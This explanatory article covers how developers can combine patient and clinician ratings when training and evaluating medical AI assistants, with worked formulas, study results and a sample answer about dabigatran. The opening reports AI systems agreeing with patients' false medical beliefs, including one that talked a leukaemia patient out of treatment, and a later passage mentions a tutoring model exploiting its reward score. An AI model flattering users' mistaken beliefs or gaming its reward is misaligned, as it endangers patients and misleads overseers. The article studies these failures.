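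The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, so people who use it might get different results. Because they tested finished models, the study can't show how much of this behaviour came from preference training, but they cite earlier research which found that reward models favour agreement.

Agreeing with a patient's mistake can be fatal. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. He refused the treatment even after two doctors contradicted the AI, and he relented too late for it to save him.

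Models adopted the false beliefs of simulated patients most often, in 43.0% of conversations, when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of doctors dismissing them. For the other kinds of patient, including one who cited things they had read on a forum or website, models did so in 12.6% to 21.9% of conversations on average. Real patients with rare diseases often wait a long time for a diagnosis and have to argue with doctors to get one, so an assistant that never changed its answer would fail them too. It should ask such a patient about symptoms and test results that might change the diagnosis, and revise its answer if they do.

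## Combining patient and clinician ratings in training

A developer with ratings from both patients and clinicians has to decide which answer training should favour when the two groups disagree. Suppose someone who has taken an antidepressant for six years asks how to stop. Answer A is warm and encouraging but says two weeks is long enough. Answer B is drier and recommends cutting the dose in stages, at a speed the person agrees with their prescriber. Here are invented scores, from 0 to 1, from clinicians and from patients who have never tried to stop:

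| Answer | Patients' score | Clinicians' score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A developer could combine patient and clinician ratings by adding the scores, requiring a minimum score from clinicians, weighting each source by how often it is right, or looking for answers that both groups accept.

### A weighted sum

The simplest method gives the patients' score $p$ a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the clinicians' score $c$ the rest:

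$$\text{score} = wp + (1-w)c$$

With equal weights, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. A overtakes it once

$$0.9w + 0.4(1-w) > 0.6w + 0.8(1-w)$$

which happens when $w$ exceeds $4/7$, or about 0.57. A pleasant tone has then bought a clinical error, and training will make the two-week advice more likely.

A weighted sum works better when every answer is clinically sound. If answer A gave good advice and clinicians scored it 0.78, it would win at any patient weight above about 0.06. That seems right, since patients clearly prefer it and clinicians rate it only slightly lower.

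The weights can also be misleading. If patients' scores range from 0.2 to 0.9 and clinicians' only from 0.6 to 0.8, patients' scores can move the total 3.5 times as far as clinicians' scores, even with equal weights. Developers can rescale both sets of scores to the same range, but a trivial difference between clinicians' scores may then count as much as a serious one.

Averaging over many questions can also hide serious failures on a few of them. If 98 routine answers each improve by 0.05 and two emergency answers fall from 1 to 0, the average still rises by about 0.03. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical model to decide what to ask and when to act in simulated tasks. When they rewarded only the outcome, the average reward often rose while the model failed on rare, high-risk cases, sometimes because it acted after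 a single question. Their diagnostic test set had only two high-risk cases, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

An average can also hide errors about whole groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example of two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% of people prefer an option and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50% exactly. Developers should therefore report patients' and clinicians' scores separately, whichever formula they train with.

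### Training on empathy and safety together

Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, tested a weighted sum of empathy and safety. They trained the small model Mistral-7B to answer posts from mental health forums on Reddit. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), extends DPO to several goals. Given a more empathetic reply $y_w$ and a less empathetic one $y_l$, training reduces

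$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)] - w_S\,[S(y_w) - S(y_l)]}{w_E}\right)$$

As in DPO, $g(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made a reply, and $\beta$ limits how far the model drifts. $S(y)$ is a safety score from a separate reward model, and $w_E$ and $w_S$ are the weights on empathy and safety, here 0.5 each. If $E(y)$ is the empathy score that would explain the raters' choices, the loss is lowest when

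$$\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)] = w_E\,[E(y_w) - E(y_l)] + w_S\,[S(y_w) - S(y_l)]$$

The right-hand side is the difference between two weighted sums. Suppose one reply is 2 points more empathetic than another but 1 point less safe. The difference is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, so training favours the less safe reply. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the model writing that reply rather than the other by $e^5$, or about 148. A large enough gain in empathy can therefore outweigh a loss in safety, although Beikzadeh and colleagues argue that including safety in the reward stops a model from sacrificing safety to please patients.

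They compared seven models on 600 posts. These are the average win rates of the five they trained:

| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Both goals in a single DPO loss | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Two DPO models, merged after training | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

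Compared with DPO on empathy alone, MODPO gained about 15 points on safety and lost 16 on empathy. Adding more goals seemed to reduce the benefit. The two-goal model beat the untrained one on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%. A version trained on safety and five qualities that patients value, including trust and respect for their autonomy, had an average safety win rate of 52.3% to the untrained model's 46.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

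Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people who had had a mental health disorder in the past two years, and 62.7% rated empathy as most important. GPT-5, rather than the respondents, rated the replies used in training. It played characters based on the survey answers and supplied both the empathy and the safety preferences. GPT-5 also judged the results in the table, playing a different set of characters, so any bias it has could affect both the training and the test.

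Six mental health clinicians then compared the six-goal model with the untrained one on 100 posts, and generally preferred the trained model. They agreed with each other about safety only a little more than chance (0.184, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the clinicians' votes on safety weren't tied, GPT-5 matched the majority in 71.6% of cases, while individual clinicians matched the majority of their colleagues in 80.0%. The study shows that training can balance two goals, but it did not combine patients' ratings with clinicians'.

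No published study appears to have trained a model on ratings from both real patients and clinicians, though researchers do use both groups to evaluate finished models. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of patients' and physicians' perspectives on AI advice about type 2 diabetes, included seven physicians' ratings of answers from four chatbots. ERNIE Bot scored high on procedure because its style was direct and step-by-step, but its facts were poor on safety-critical questions. Averaging scores can therefore hide a dangerous answer even when they all come from one physician.

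### A clinical minimum

A developer can prevent this trade by first discarding every answer that clinicians score too low, then choosing the one that patients like best:

$$\max_y\; p(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(y) \geq 0.6$$

Answer A's score of 0.4 is below the minimum, so B is chosen however much patients like A. If no answer reaches the minimum, the assistant needs a fallback, such as saying what it doesn't know and referring the person to a pharmacist or doctor.

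Doctor-R1, a small model trained on simulated consultations, uses a version of this rule. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor-R1*, had an AI judge score each reply on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning, accuracy and empathy. The reward for a reply was

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if safety} < \epsilon \\ -0.75 & \text{otherwise, if reasoning or accuracy} < \epsilon \\ \sum_i w_i S_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

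where $\epsilon$ is the threshold for failure, $S_i$ is the score for each quality and $w_i$ is its weight. Lai and colleagues adopted the veto because serious errors can average out in a weighted sum. With equal weights, a reply that scored 1 on seven qualities and 0 on safety would get $7/8 = 0.875$ from the sum alone. With the veto it gets −1.

When Lai and colleagues trained Doctor-R1 without the scores for individual replies, its HealthBench result fell from 36.3 to 32.6, and its empathy score on another test fell from 93.8 to 63.2. They removed the whole scoring formula, so the comparison doesn't show how much the veto contributed. Five people without medical training compared the finished model's conversations with those of four other models and ranked it first for clarity, empathy and two other qualities. Two physicians rated its clinical skill. None of these people supplied the training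 scores.

*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a similar veto in a model that teaches medicine by asking students questions. The developers added it after early versions learned to exploit a general score for educational quality. A reply that fails to correct unsafe reasoning now gets a large penalty, however helpful it seems.

A clinical minimum fails when the clinical standard is wrong. In 2015, many clinicians would have given a low score to an answer saying that antidepressant withdrawal can last for months. The minimum would have excluded that answer even if every patient who had been through withdrawal gave it full marks. A weighted sum would at least have given their ratings some influence.

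Ratings are also noisy, which matters a great deal near a cut-off. Suppose each clinician passes a particular unsafe answer 20% of the time and a particular good one 90% of the time. If three clinicians judge independently and all three must pass an answer, the unsafe one gets through 0.8% of the time and the good one 73% of the time. Developers might reasonably accept losing some good answers about doses and use a looser rule for advice about sleep.

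Once answers meet the minimum clinician rating, the simple rule ranks them only by patient ratings. An answer rated 0.60 by clinicians and 0.90 by patients would therefore beat one rated 0.95 by clinicians and 0.89 by patients. Doctor-R1 avoids this by using a weighted sum to score replies that pass its veto.

### Weighting by reliability

When patients and clinicians disagree about a medical claim, a developer can ask how likely the claim is to be true, given how often each source has been right. Suppose a forum report that is right 60% of the time supports a claim, and an expert panel that is right 80% of the time rejects it. If the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the odds are now

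$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.375$$

so the claim is 27% likely to be true. A developer could reward an answer for being about that confident, for example by calling the claim possible but doubtful.

Each further independent report multiplies the odds by 1.5. Three reports bring the probability to 46% and four bring it to 56%, so it takes four to outweigh the panel. With ten, the odds are $1.5^{10} \times 0.25 \approx 14.4$, and the claim is about 94% likely. If the ten reports are copies of a single one, the probability stays at 27%. Likewise, ten doctors who reject a claim because they have all read the same guideline count as one source.

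The method suits a new side effect that people on separate forums describe in different words before researchers have studied it. It works badly when nobody knows how reliable the reports are, because small errors multiply:

| How often a forum report is right | Probability after one report and the panel | After ten independent reports and the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 94% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% |
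| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 45% | 17% | 3% |

If a developer assumes forum reports are right 60% of the time when the true figure is 45%, they will be almost sure of a claim that is very likely false. Accuracy also varies widely between forums and topics, so developers can't safely apply a figure from diabetes forums to heart failure. The calculation applies only to medical claims, because a preference, such as wanting to taper slowly, isn't correct or incorrect.

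### Agreement across groups

A developer can also favour answers that people accept even when they usually disagree, an approach called bridging. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, gives a simple version. Each statement gets the approval of whichever group likes it least:

$$\text{score}(y) = \min_G\, a(y, G)$$

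where $a(y, G)$ is the approval of statement $y$ in group $G$. Answer A gets 0.4 and answer B gets 0.6, so B wins. Unlike a clinical minimum, this also lets patients block an answer, for instance one that is medically correct but contemptuous.

Community Notes, the system in which users of X correct misleading posts, doesn't ask raters which group they belong to. It works out their viewpoints from their ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who built the system at Twitter under that earlier name, predict user $u$'s rating of note $n$, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

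$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
- $i_u$ is how generous this user is.
- $f_u$ is the user's viewpoint, a position on a single scale, and $f_n$ is the note's.
- $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note once the software has allowed for all of that.

The software looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

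$$\sum_{u,n} (r_{un} - \hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

The first part measures the error in the predictions, and the rest penalises large values. Because the penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on viewpoints, the software attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high $i_n$ only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. In the original version, X showed a note to everyone if its $i_n$ reached 0.40 and labelled it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

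Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. We ignore the penalties and assume that the general and personal terms $\mu + i_u$ add up to 0.3 for everyone. All of the larger group and none of the smaller group find note X helpful, while 75% of each group find note Y helpful. X would win a simple vote by 80% to 75%. But the model fits the split over X with a viewpoint of 0.5, which leaves $i_n = 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. Y has a viewpoint of 0 and $i_n = 0.75 - 0.3 = 0.45$, so only Y appears.

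Bridging seems to select more useful notes than voting does. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than those who saw no note. For notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful, the reduction was 22%. The team used that survey to choose its algorithm, so the survey probably overstated the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey of notes that the algorithm scored highly, the reduction was 26%.

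### What the COVID-19 vaccine notes got right

John Ayers and colleagues found 657 Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X from the year to December 2023, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. The team, which included an infectious disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205 (CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*). They judged 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and one note (0.5%) inaccurate. About half the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets, and 7% cited sources such as blogs and tabloids.

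The sample consisted mostly of easy cases. Nimit Desai, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation, and 37% of them concerned conspiracy theories. Neither account mentions a comparison with notes that didn't win agreement, so the result doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from bridging. The researchers also couldn't measure whether the notes changed what people believed or did. The health notes in *Beyond the Crowd*, which covered a wider range of topics, did less well.

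### Whether a correct minority report would get through

Bridging would probably hold back a correct report that only patients believed. Suppose that in 2015, 95% of patients but only 20% of clinicians rated the statement that withdrawal can last for months as helpful. If patients have a viewpoint of +1 and clinicians −1, the simplified model gives the statement $i_n = 0.575 - 0.3 = 0.275$. This score would stay below 0.40 however many more patients agreed. The lowest-approval formula would give the statement 0.20.

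Community Notes can be this cautious because a post without a note is no worse than it was before, but an assistant has to respond to the person who asks. If training discourages the correct answer, the assistant may instead say that the symptoms must be a relapse.

Raters may also stop reporting what they think if they are penalised for disagreeing. In September 2022, X made people's right to write notes depend on how often their ratings had matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained had moved closer to the centre on average. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to notes on controversial topics, including public health, also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

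These shifts could have other causes, since new people kept joining and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. But people who were already active shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that the rule had an effect. A developer who dropped patient raters for disagreeing with the majority would give the remaining raters the same reason to conform.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters who are consistent. After fitting the model, they calculate how far each of a person's ratings $r_{un}$ was from the prediction $\hat r_{un}$, then weight that person's ratings by

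$$\frac{1}{\sigma_u^2}, \quad \text{where } \sigma_u^2 = \text{the average of } (r_{un} - \hat r_{un})^2 \text{ over the notes they rated}$$

Someone whose ratings are typically 0.1 from the prediction gets four times the weight of someone whose ratings are typically 0.2 away. Because the prediction allows for each person's viewpoint, a steady dissenter keeps their influence. On Community Notes data, this weighting lowered the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. But consistent people aren't necessarily right. Someone who approves every answer that recommends a detox diet would keep their influence, just as the patient who was right about withdrawal would.

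X still places raters on a single scale, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). On a health platform, that scale might capture politics or trust in vaccines instead of the difference between patients and clinicians. A developer who wants those two groups to agree would do better to identify them and use the lowest-approval formula. Adding groups, such as patients with dark skin or people in long-term withdrawal, protects more minorities but blocks more good answers. If each of five groups independently accepts a good answer 80% of the time, all five accept it only 33% of the time.

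### Two claims with the same ratings

Suppose patients rate their preferred answer 0.9 and the clinicians' preferred answer 0.4, while clinicians rate them 0.3 and 0.8. These scores could arise when patients are right, as they were in 2015 about whether withdrawal can last eight months, or when they are wrong, as they were in 2010 about whether people with multiple sclerosis should have their veins widened.

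| Method | Answer it chooses to both questions |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The patients' if their weight is above 0.5, the clinicians' if it is below |
| Clinical minimum of 0.6 | The clinicians' |
| Lowest approval in either group | The clinicians', by 0.4 to 0.3 |

Each of these methods gets exactly one of the two questions right, and adjusting the weight or the minimum only changes which one, because nothing in the ratings distinguishes the questions.

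Reliability weighting can distinguish strong patient evidence from weak, but only if the developer sets reliability for each kind of report instead of for a whole forum. In Zamboni's trial of vein-widening, patients improved about as often after the sham procedure as after the real one. A report of improvement is therefore about as likely whether or not the procedure works, and even many such reports should hardly change the odds that it does. Relapse doesn't easily explain brain zaps, so a few independent accounts of them after a dose cut are much stronger evidence of withdrawal. However, someone has to estimate these likelihoods, and a clinician who is sure that withdrawal ends within two weeks may well attribute brain zaps in the third month to something else.

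## Presenting patient experience beside clinical advice

When patients and clinicians disagree, training has to favour one answer over another, but an assistant can report both views in one answer and explain what supports each. How it should do this depends on whether the disagreement is about facts or about what matters to the patient.

### Three forms of pluralism

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, describe three ways for a model to reflect more than one set of values, which Taylor Sorensen and others had defined a year earlier:

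- An Overton answer covers the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model adopts a perspective that someone specifies.
- A distributional model gives different answers in the same proportions as a population would.

An Overton answer to someone stopping an antidepressant after six years would explain why some people taper over months and others over years. A steerable model could answer from the viewpoint of a person who would accept years of small dose reductions to avoid a bad withdrawal. If 70% of patients preferred the faster taper, a distributional model would recommend it about 70% of the time. That might help a researcher simulate a survey, but a patient gets only one answer and wouldn't know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

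Shetty and colleagues collected 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions to test all three forms in health. For the Overton test, 1,649 situations each have a list of values, with about seven values per list on average. The list for "Abstain from vaccination" includes health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. Software calculates the percentage of the listed values that an answer covers.

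Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, tried to improve coverage with a method called EthosAgents. For each situation, one model invents six characters with different values, ethical theories, emotions and roles, such as a "Public Health Steward" who wants to reduce harm to the population. A second model writes a comment from each character's viewpoint, and the main model summarises the comments. The table combines results from both papers:

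| Main model | No special instruction | Told to be pluralistic | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 23.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 42.7% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 21.1% |

EthosAgents beat the uninstructed model in five of seven cases, but a simple instruction in only three. Zhong and colleagues left the instruction out of their comparison. The result for Qwen2.5-14B is also doubtful, because they give 25.5% elsewhere for what seems to be the same set-up. EthosAgents did better on the other two forms of pluralism, beating the other methods they tested with nearly every model.

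All these models are old, and most are small, so current assistants may cover more. The scoring also favours long answers, since each extra sentence is another chance to match a value. When people checked a tenth of the VITAL items, they judged only 80% of those to be about health.

### Whether the range should include false views

VITAL's lists contain values, not factual claims. Someone can refuse a vaccine because they put autonomy first, without believing that vaccines cause autism. An answer can therefore cover every reasonable value and still reject the claim about autism. The answer may need to mention that claim, because a parent who has read it will wonder whether it is true, but should say that the evidence contradicts it.

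When a fact is uncertain, an answer should include the competing estimates. An answer about antidepressant withdrawal, for example, should give both disputed estimates of the share of people who get symptoms, 31% and 55%.

Deciding which claims are false is the hard part. Guidelines alone aren't enough, as the dispute over long-lasting antidepressant withdrawal showed. A better test is whether studies capable of detecting an effect have found none. Trials comparing vein-widening with a sham procedure found no benefit in multiple sclerosis, but few studies have followed people for long enough after they stopped antidepressants to rule out long-lasting withdrawal.

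The other two forms of pluralism handle false beliefs worse. A distributional model would repeat a misconception as often as the population does, and a model prompted to answer like a forum member may reproduce the forum's mistakes along with its values.

### Acknowledging a preference without acting on it

An assistant that asks what a patient wants also has to use the reply. Basu (2026) tested whether models do this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, using two cases based on American care notes, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each version of a case included a different patient preference, such as quality of life over length of life, or none at all. Four models recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

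All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. That is 13% to 27% of the 4-point maximum. (Basu's text gives 3% to 7%, apparently after dividing by four twice.) DeepSeek-R1's recommendations always shifted in the direction Basu expected, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

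Even with no stated preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of a stated preference on any of the models. A patient's choice of chatbot could therefore affect the advice more than telling the chatbot what they want.

These results don't show how far the models should have moved, because no clinician judged that. A preference for natural remedies shouldn't much change advice about chest pain that might be a heart attack. Also, a model that starts at 2 can become only one point more cautious. The models rated their own recommendations, Basu ran each version once, and newer models have since come out.

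Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not help. Making it score each option against those values increased the average shift from 0.67 to 0.92 points, but this was tested on a single case and the increase could be due to chance. Patients can check for themselves by stating the opposite preference and seeing whether the advice changes.

### Summarising what patients wrote

An assistant that describes patients' experiences usually has to condense many posts, as Google's withdrawn "What People Suggest" did. *Summarizing Online Patient Conversations Using Generative Language Models* (Nair, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on posts from breast cancer forums. One trained annotator wrote 127 reference summaries, one for each symptom or treatment, spending about three and a half hours on each. The researchers measured how closely the models' summaries matched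 124 of these in wording and meaning. GPT-3.5 did best, and the researchers judged its summaries accurate and plausible.

Nair and colleagues' 2024 preprint includes a less reassuring example about carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug. The annotator listed heart damage among the side effects, but none of GPT-3.5's three summaries mentioned it. All three mentioned hearing loss and tinnitus, which the annotator had not. Perhaps the annotator overlooked these, or perhaps GPT-3.5 added them from its general training. It is unclear which, because the study left measuring invented content to future work.

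GPT-3.5 may have left out the heart damage because it never received the relevant posts. The collections averaged about 4,200 words, but the researchers cut the text to 1,024 tokens to fit the models. Current models can take in far more text. One summary also reported that patients used bicarbonate and calcium carbonate to improve their blood pH, without indicating whether this works.

Direct quotations make fabrications easier to catch. *Evidotes* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for people reading health posts on Reddit. The extension uses a language model to write short claims related to a post, and shows research findings and other patients' posts under each claim. Of 621 quotations, 97% matched their source exactly or closely. But an accurate quotation doesn't guarantee a sound claim. In one case, the model used a discussion of an experimental cell therapy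 to support a general statement about monitoring thyroid disease.

Summaries can also lose the patient's voice. The mental health peer workers in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) noticed that models tended to write "patient" and "compliance" where the workers would write "service user" and "choice". *Disentangling Threads* (2026) reports that researchers who study online forums wanted summaries alongside the original text, not in place of it. An assistant could address both concerns by quoting a few of the writer's own words and linking to the post.

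### What a chatbot lacks compared with a community

People with diabetes seem to find a chatbot more credible than comforting. In *Generative AI Chatbot for Diabetes Management*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 24 Korean patients use a chatbot based on GPT-4 that searched vetted medical sources. The patients rated its credibility 4.08 out of 5, its emotional support 3.42 and its empathy 3.08. One patient described learning a lot about managing blood sugar from online communities, but wanted the chatbot to check whether the tips applied to everyone.

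*Adults' Experiences and Perceptions of Electronic Devices for Diabetes Self‐Management*, a review of type 1 diabetes studies, found that people valued comparing experiences and feeling understood by others with the same difficulties. Participants in *Developing a Quality Improvement Framework to Enhance the Health System User Experience* also mentioned role models. In *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026), people with chronic illnesses explained that AI could tell them an experience was common, but a community member could tell them what it was like. An assistant can't offer that first-hand knowledge, but it can help people find someone with the same illness, which is what many of them wanted.

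A chatbot can also include a real patient's story in its answer. Yuan, Luo and colleagues built one that adds a relevant forum post to doctor-verified information about colorectal cancer (*Exploring Community-Powered Conversational Agent for Health Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025). In a lab study with 24 people, those who used it remembered more than those who used the online communities and a language model separately. Six medical experts liked the practical and emotional content of the posts but worried about their credibility.

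### A worked answer about side effects

Suppose someone with atrial fibrillation takes warfarin and is tired of the blood tests, although the results stay in range. Their doctor has offered dabigatran, but they have read forum posts about bleeding and stomach pain. They ask an assistant whether to switch. This answer uses the results of RE-LY, the large trial that compared the two drugs, and the guideline panel's ratings. The posts are invented.

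| Label | What the assistant could write |
|---|---|
| Short answer | Either drug is reasonable for you. The choice depends mostly on how much you mind the blood tests and how much you would mind stomach trouble. |
| Medical claim, moderate certainty | Dabigatran probably doesn't cause more major bleeding overall. In a trial, 66 of every 1,000 people on dabigatran had a major bleed over about two years, compared with 70 on warfarin. The true difference could be anywhere from 12 fewer to 6 more. |
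| Medical claim, low certainty | Dabigatran may cause slightly more heart attacks, about 4 extra per 1,000 people. |
| Medical claim, certainty not rated | About 11% of people in the trial had indigestion on dabigatran and 6% on warfarin, but they knew whether they were taking warfarin. |
| Experience reports | In 14 posts on one patient forum (linked), people describe stomach pain after starting dabigatran. Three found that taking it with food helped. People with problems are more likely to post, so this doesn't show how common the pain is. |
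| Your preference | A guideline panel suggests staying on warfarin if your tests are in range, partly because dabigatran costs the health system more, but it expected some people to choose differently. If the tests bother you more than the risk of indigestion, switching makes sense. Don't switch on your own, because your doctor needs to plan the change and check your kidneys. |

In their posts, patients complain of indigestion, which the panel left out of its results table even though the trial had measured it. The posts can't show how often indigestion occurs, but they give the assistant a reason to look for the trial's figure. If nobody had measured indigestion, the assistant should say that its frequency is unknown instead of guessing from the posts.

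The answer leaves out the trial's finding that dabigatran prevented strokes, because people whose tests stay in range on warfarin do about equally well on either drug. If the person replies that they dread stomach pain and can put up with the tests, the assistant should recommend staying on warfarin rather than just acknowledge the worry.

### Strong recommendations and emergencies

The panel's recommendation was conditional, so the answer could leave the choice open. But most guidelines strongly recommend statins for people with coronary artery disease. If someone with the disease wants to stop taking theirs after reading about muscle pain, the answer should start with that recommendation and explain that statins lower the risk of a heart attack.

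The assistant should still take the muscle pain seriously. It can ask when the pain started and which other drugs the person takes, explain that statins damage muscle in a minority of people, and suggest asking the doctor about a blood test, a lower dose or a different statin. Posts about muscle pain can help the person describe their own symptoms, but the assistant shouldn't present them as evidence that offsets the trials. The person can still refuse the drug. If a strong recommendation rests on poor evidence, as many do, the assistant should say so.

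In an emergency, the assistant should leave out nearly all of this, because certainty ratings and other patients' stories would only delay the person in getting help. If the person on dabigatran writes that they are vomiting blood, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance and to tell the staff that they take dabigatran.

### Long answers, false balance and unread labels

The dabigatran answer is about 200 words long, and some people would stop after the first two sentences. The specialists who reviewed the diabetes chatbot complained of needless detail. When a patient asked about corn silk water, a folk remedy, the chatbot also discussed smoking and low blood sugar. But reviewers in Mittal and colleagues' study accepted longer chatbot replies when the user had asked for information or the situation called for more detail. Adding more viewpoints also has diminishing returns. With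 Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, EthosAgents covered 43.7% of values with three characters and 44.3% with six. Assistants can put the short answer first and offer the rest on request.

Another objection is that giving research and patients' posts equal space makes them look like equally strong evidence. Claims in Evidotes drew on an average of 1.00 research papers and 1.12 Reddit posts, so one person's story could take up as much room as a trial of thousands. The extension also let people ask for only positive outcomes. Some found this comforting, but it would give a misleading picture of how often a treatment works. Zhong and colleagues warn that people could similarly pick from a range of views to justify something harmful.

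Labels can correct these impressions only if people read and understand them. In Bali and colleagues' study of 17 people with chronic illnesses, about half of the interactions ended at the overview of claims, before the person had opened any sources. A warning that posts don't show how common an experience is should therefore come right after the experience report, not behind a link.

Readers can also misinterpret a missing source. One participant decided not to follow a dietary tip because the Evidotes extension showed no research to support it. The caution was sensible, but Evidotes retrieves only ten research papers per search, so an empty section doesn't mean that researchers tested the tip and found it ineffective. Labels should distinguish between a search that found no studies and studies that found no effect.

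Participants rated how well the session met their information needs at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for their usual browsing, and their stress at 1.9, compared with 3.4. But they rated their usual browsing from memory, there was no control group, and they were sharing their screens with a researcher. The study also didn't test whether they understood the risks better. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same answer with or without labels, then ask how common they think the side effect is.
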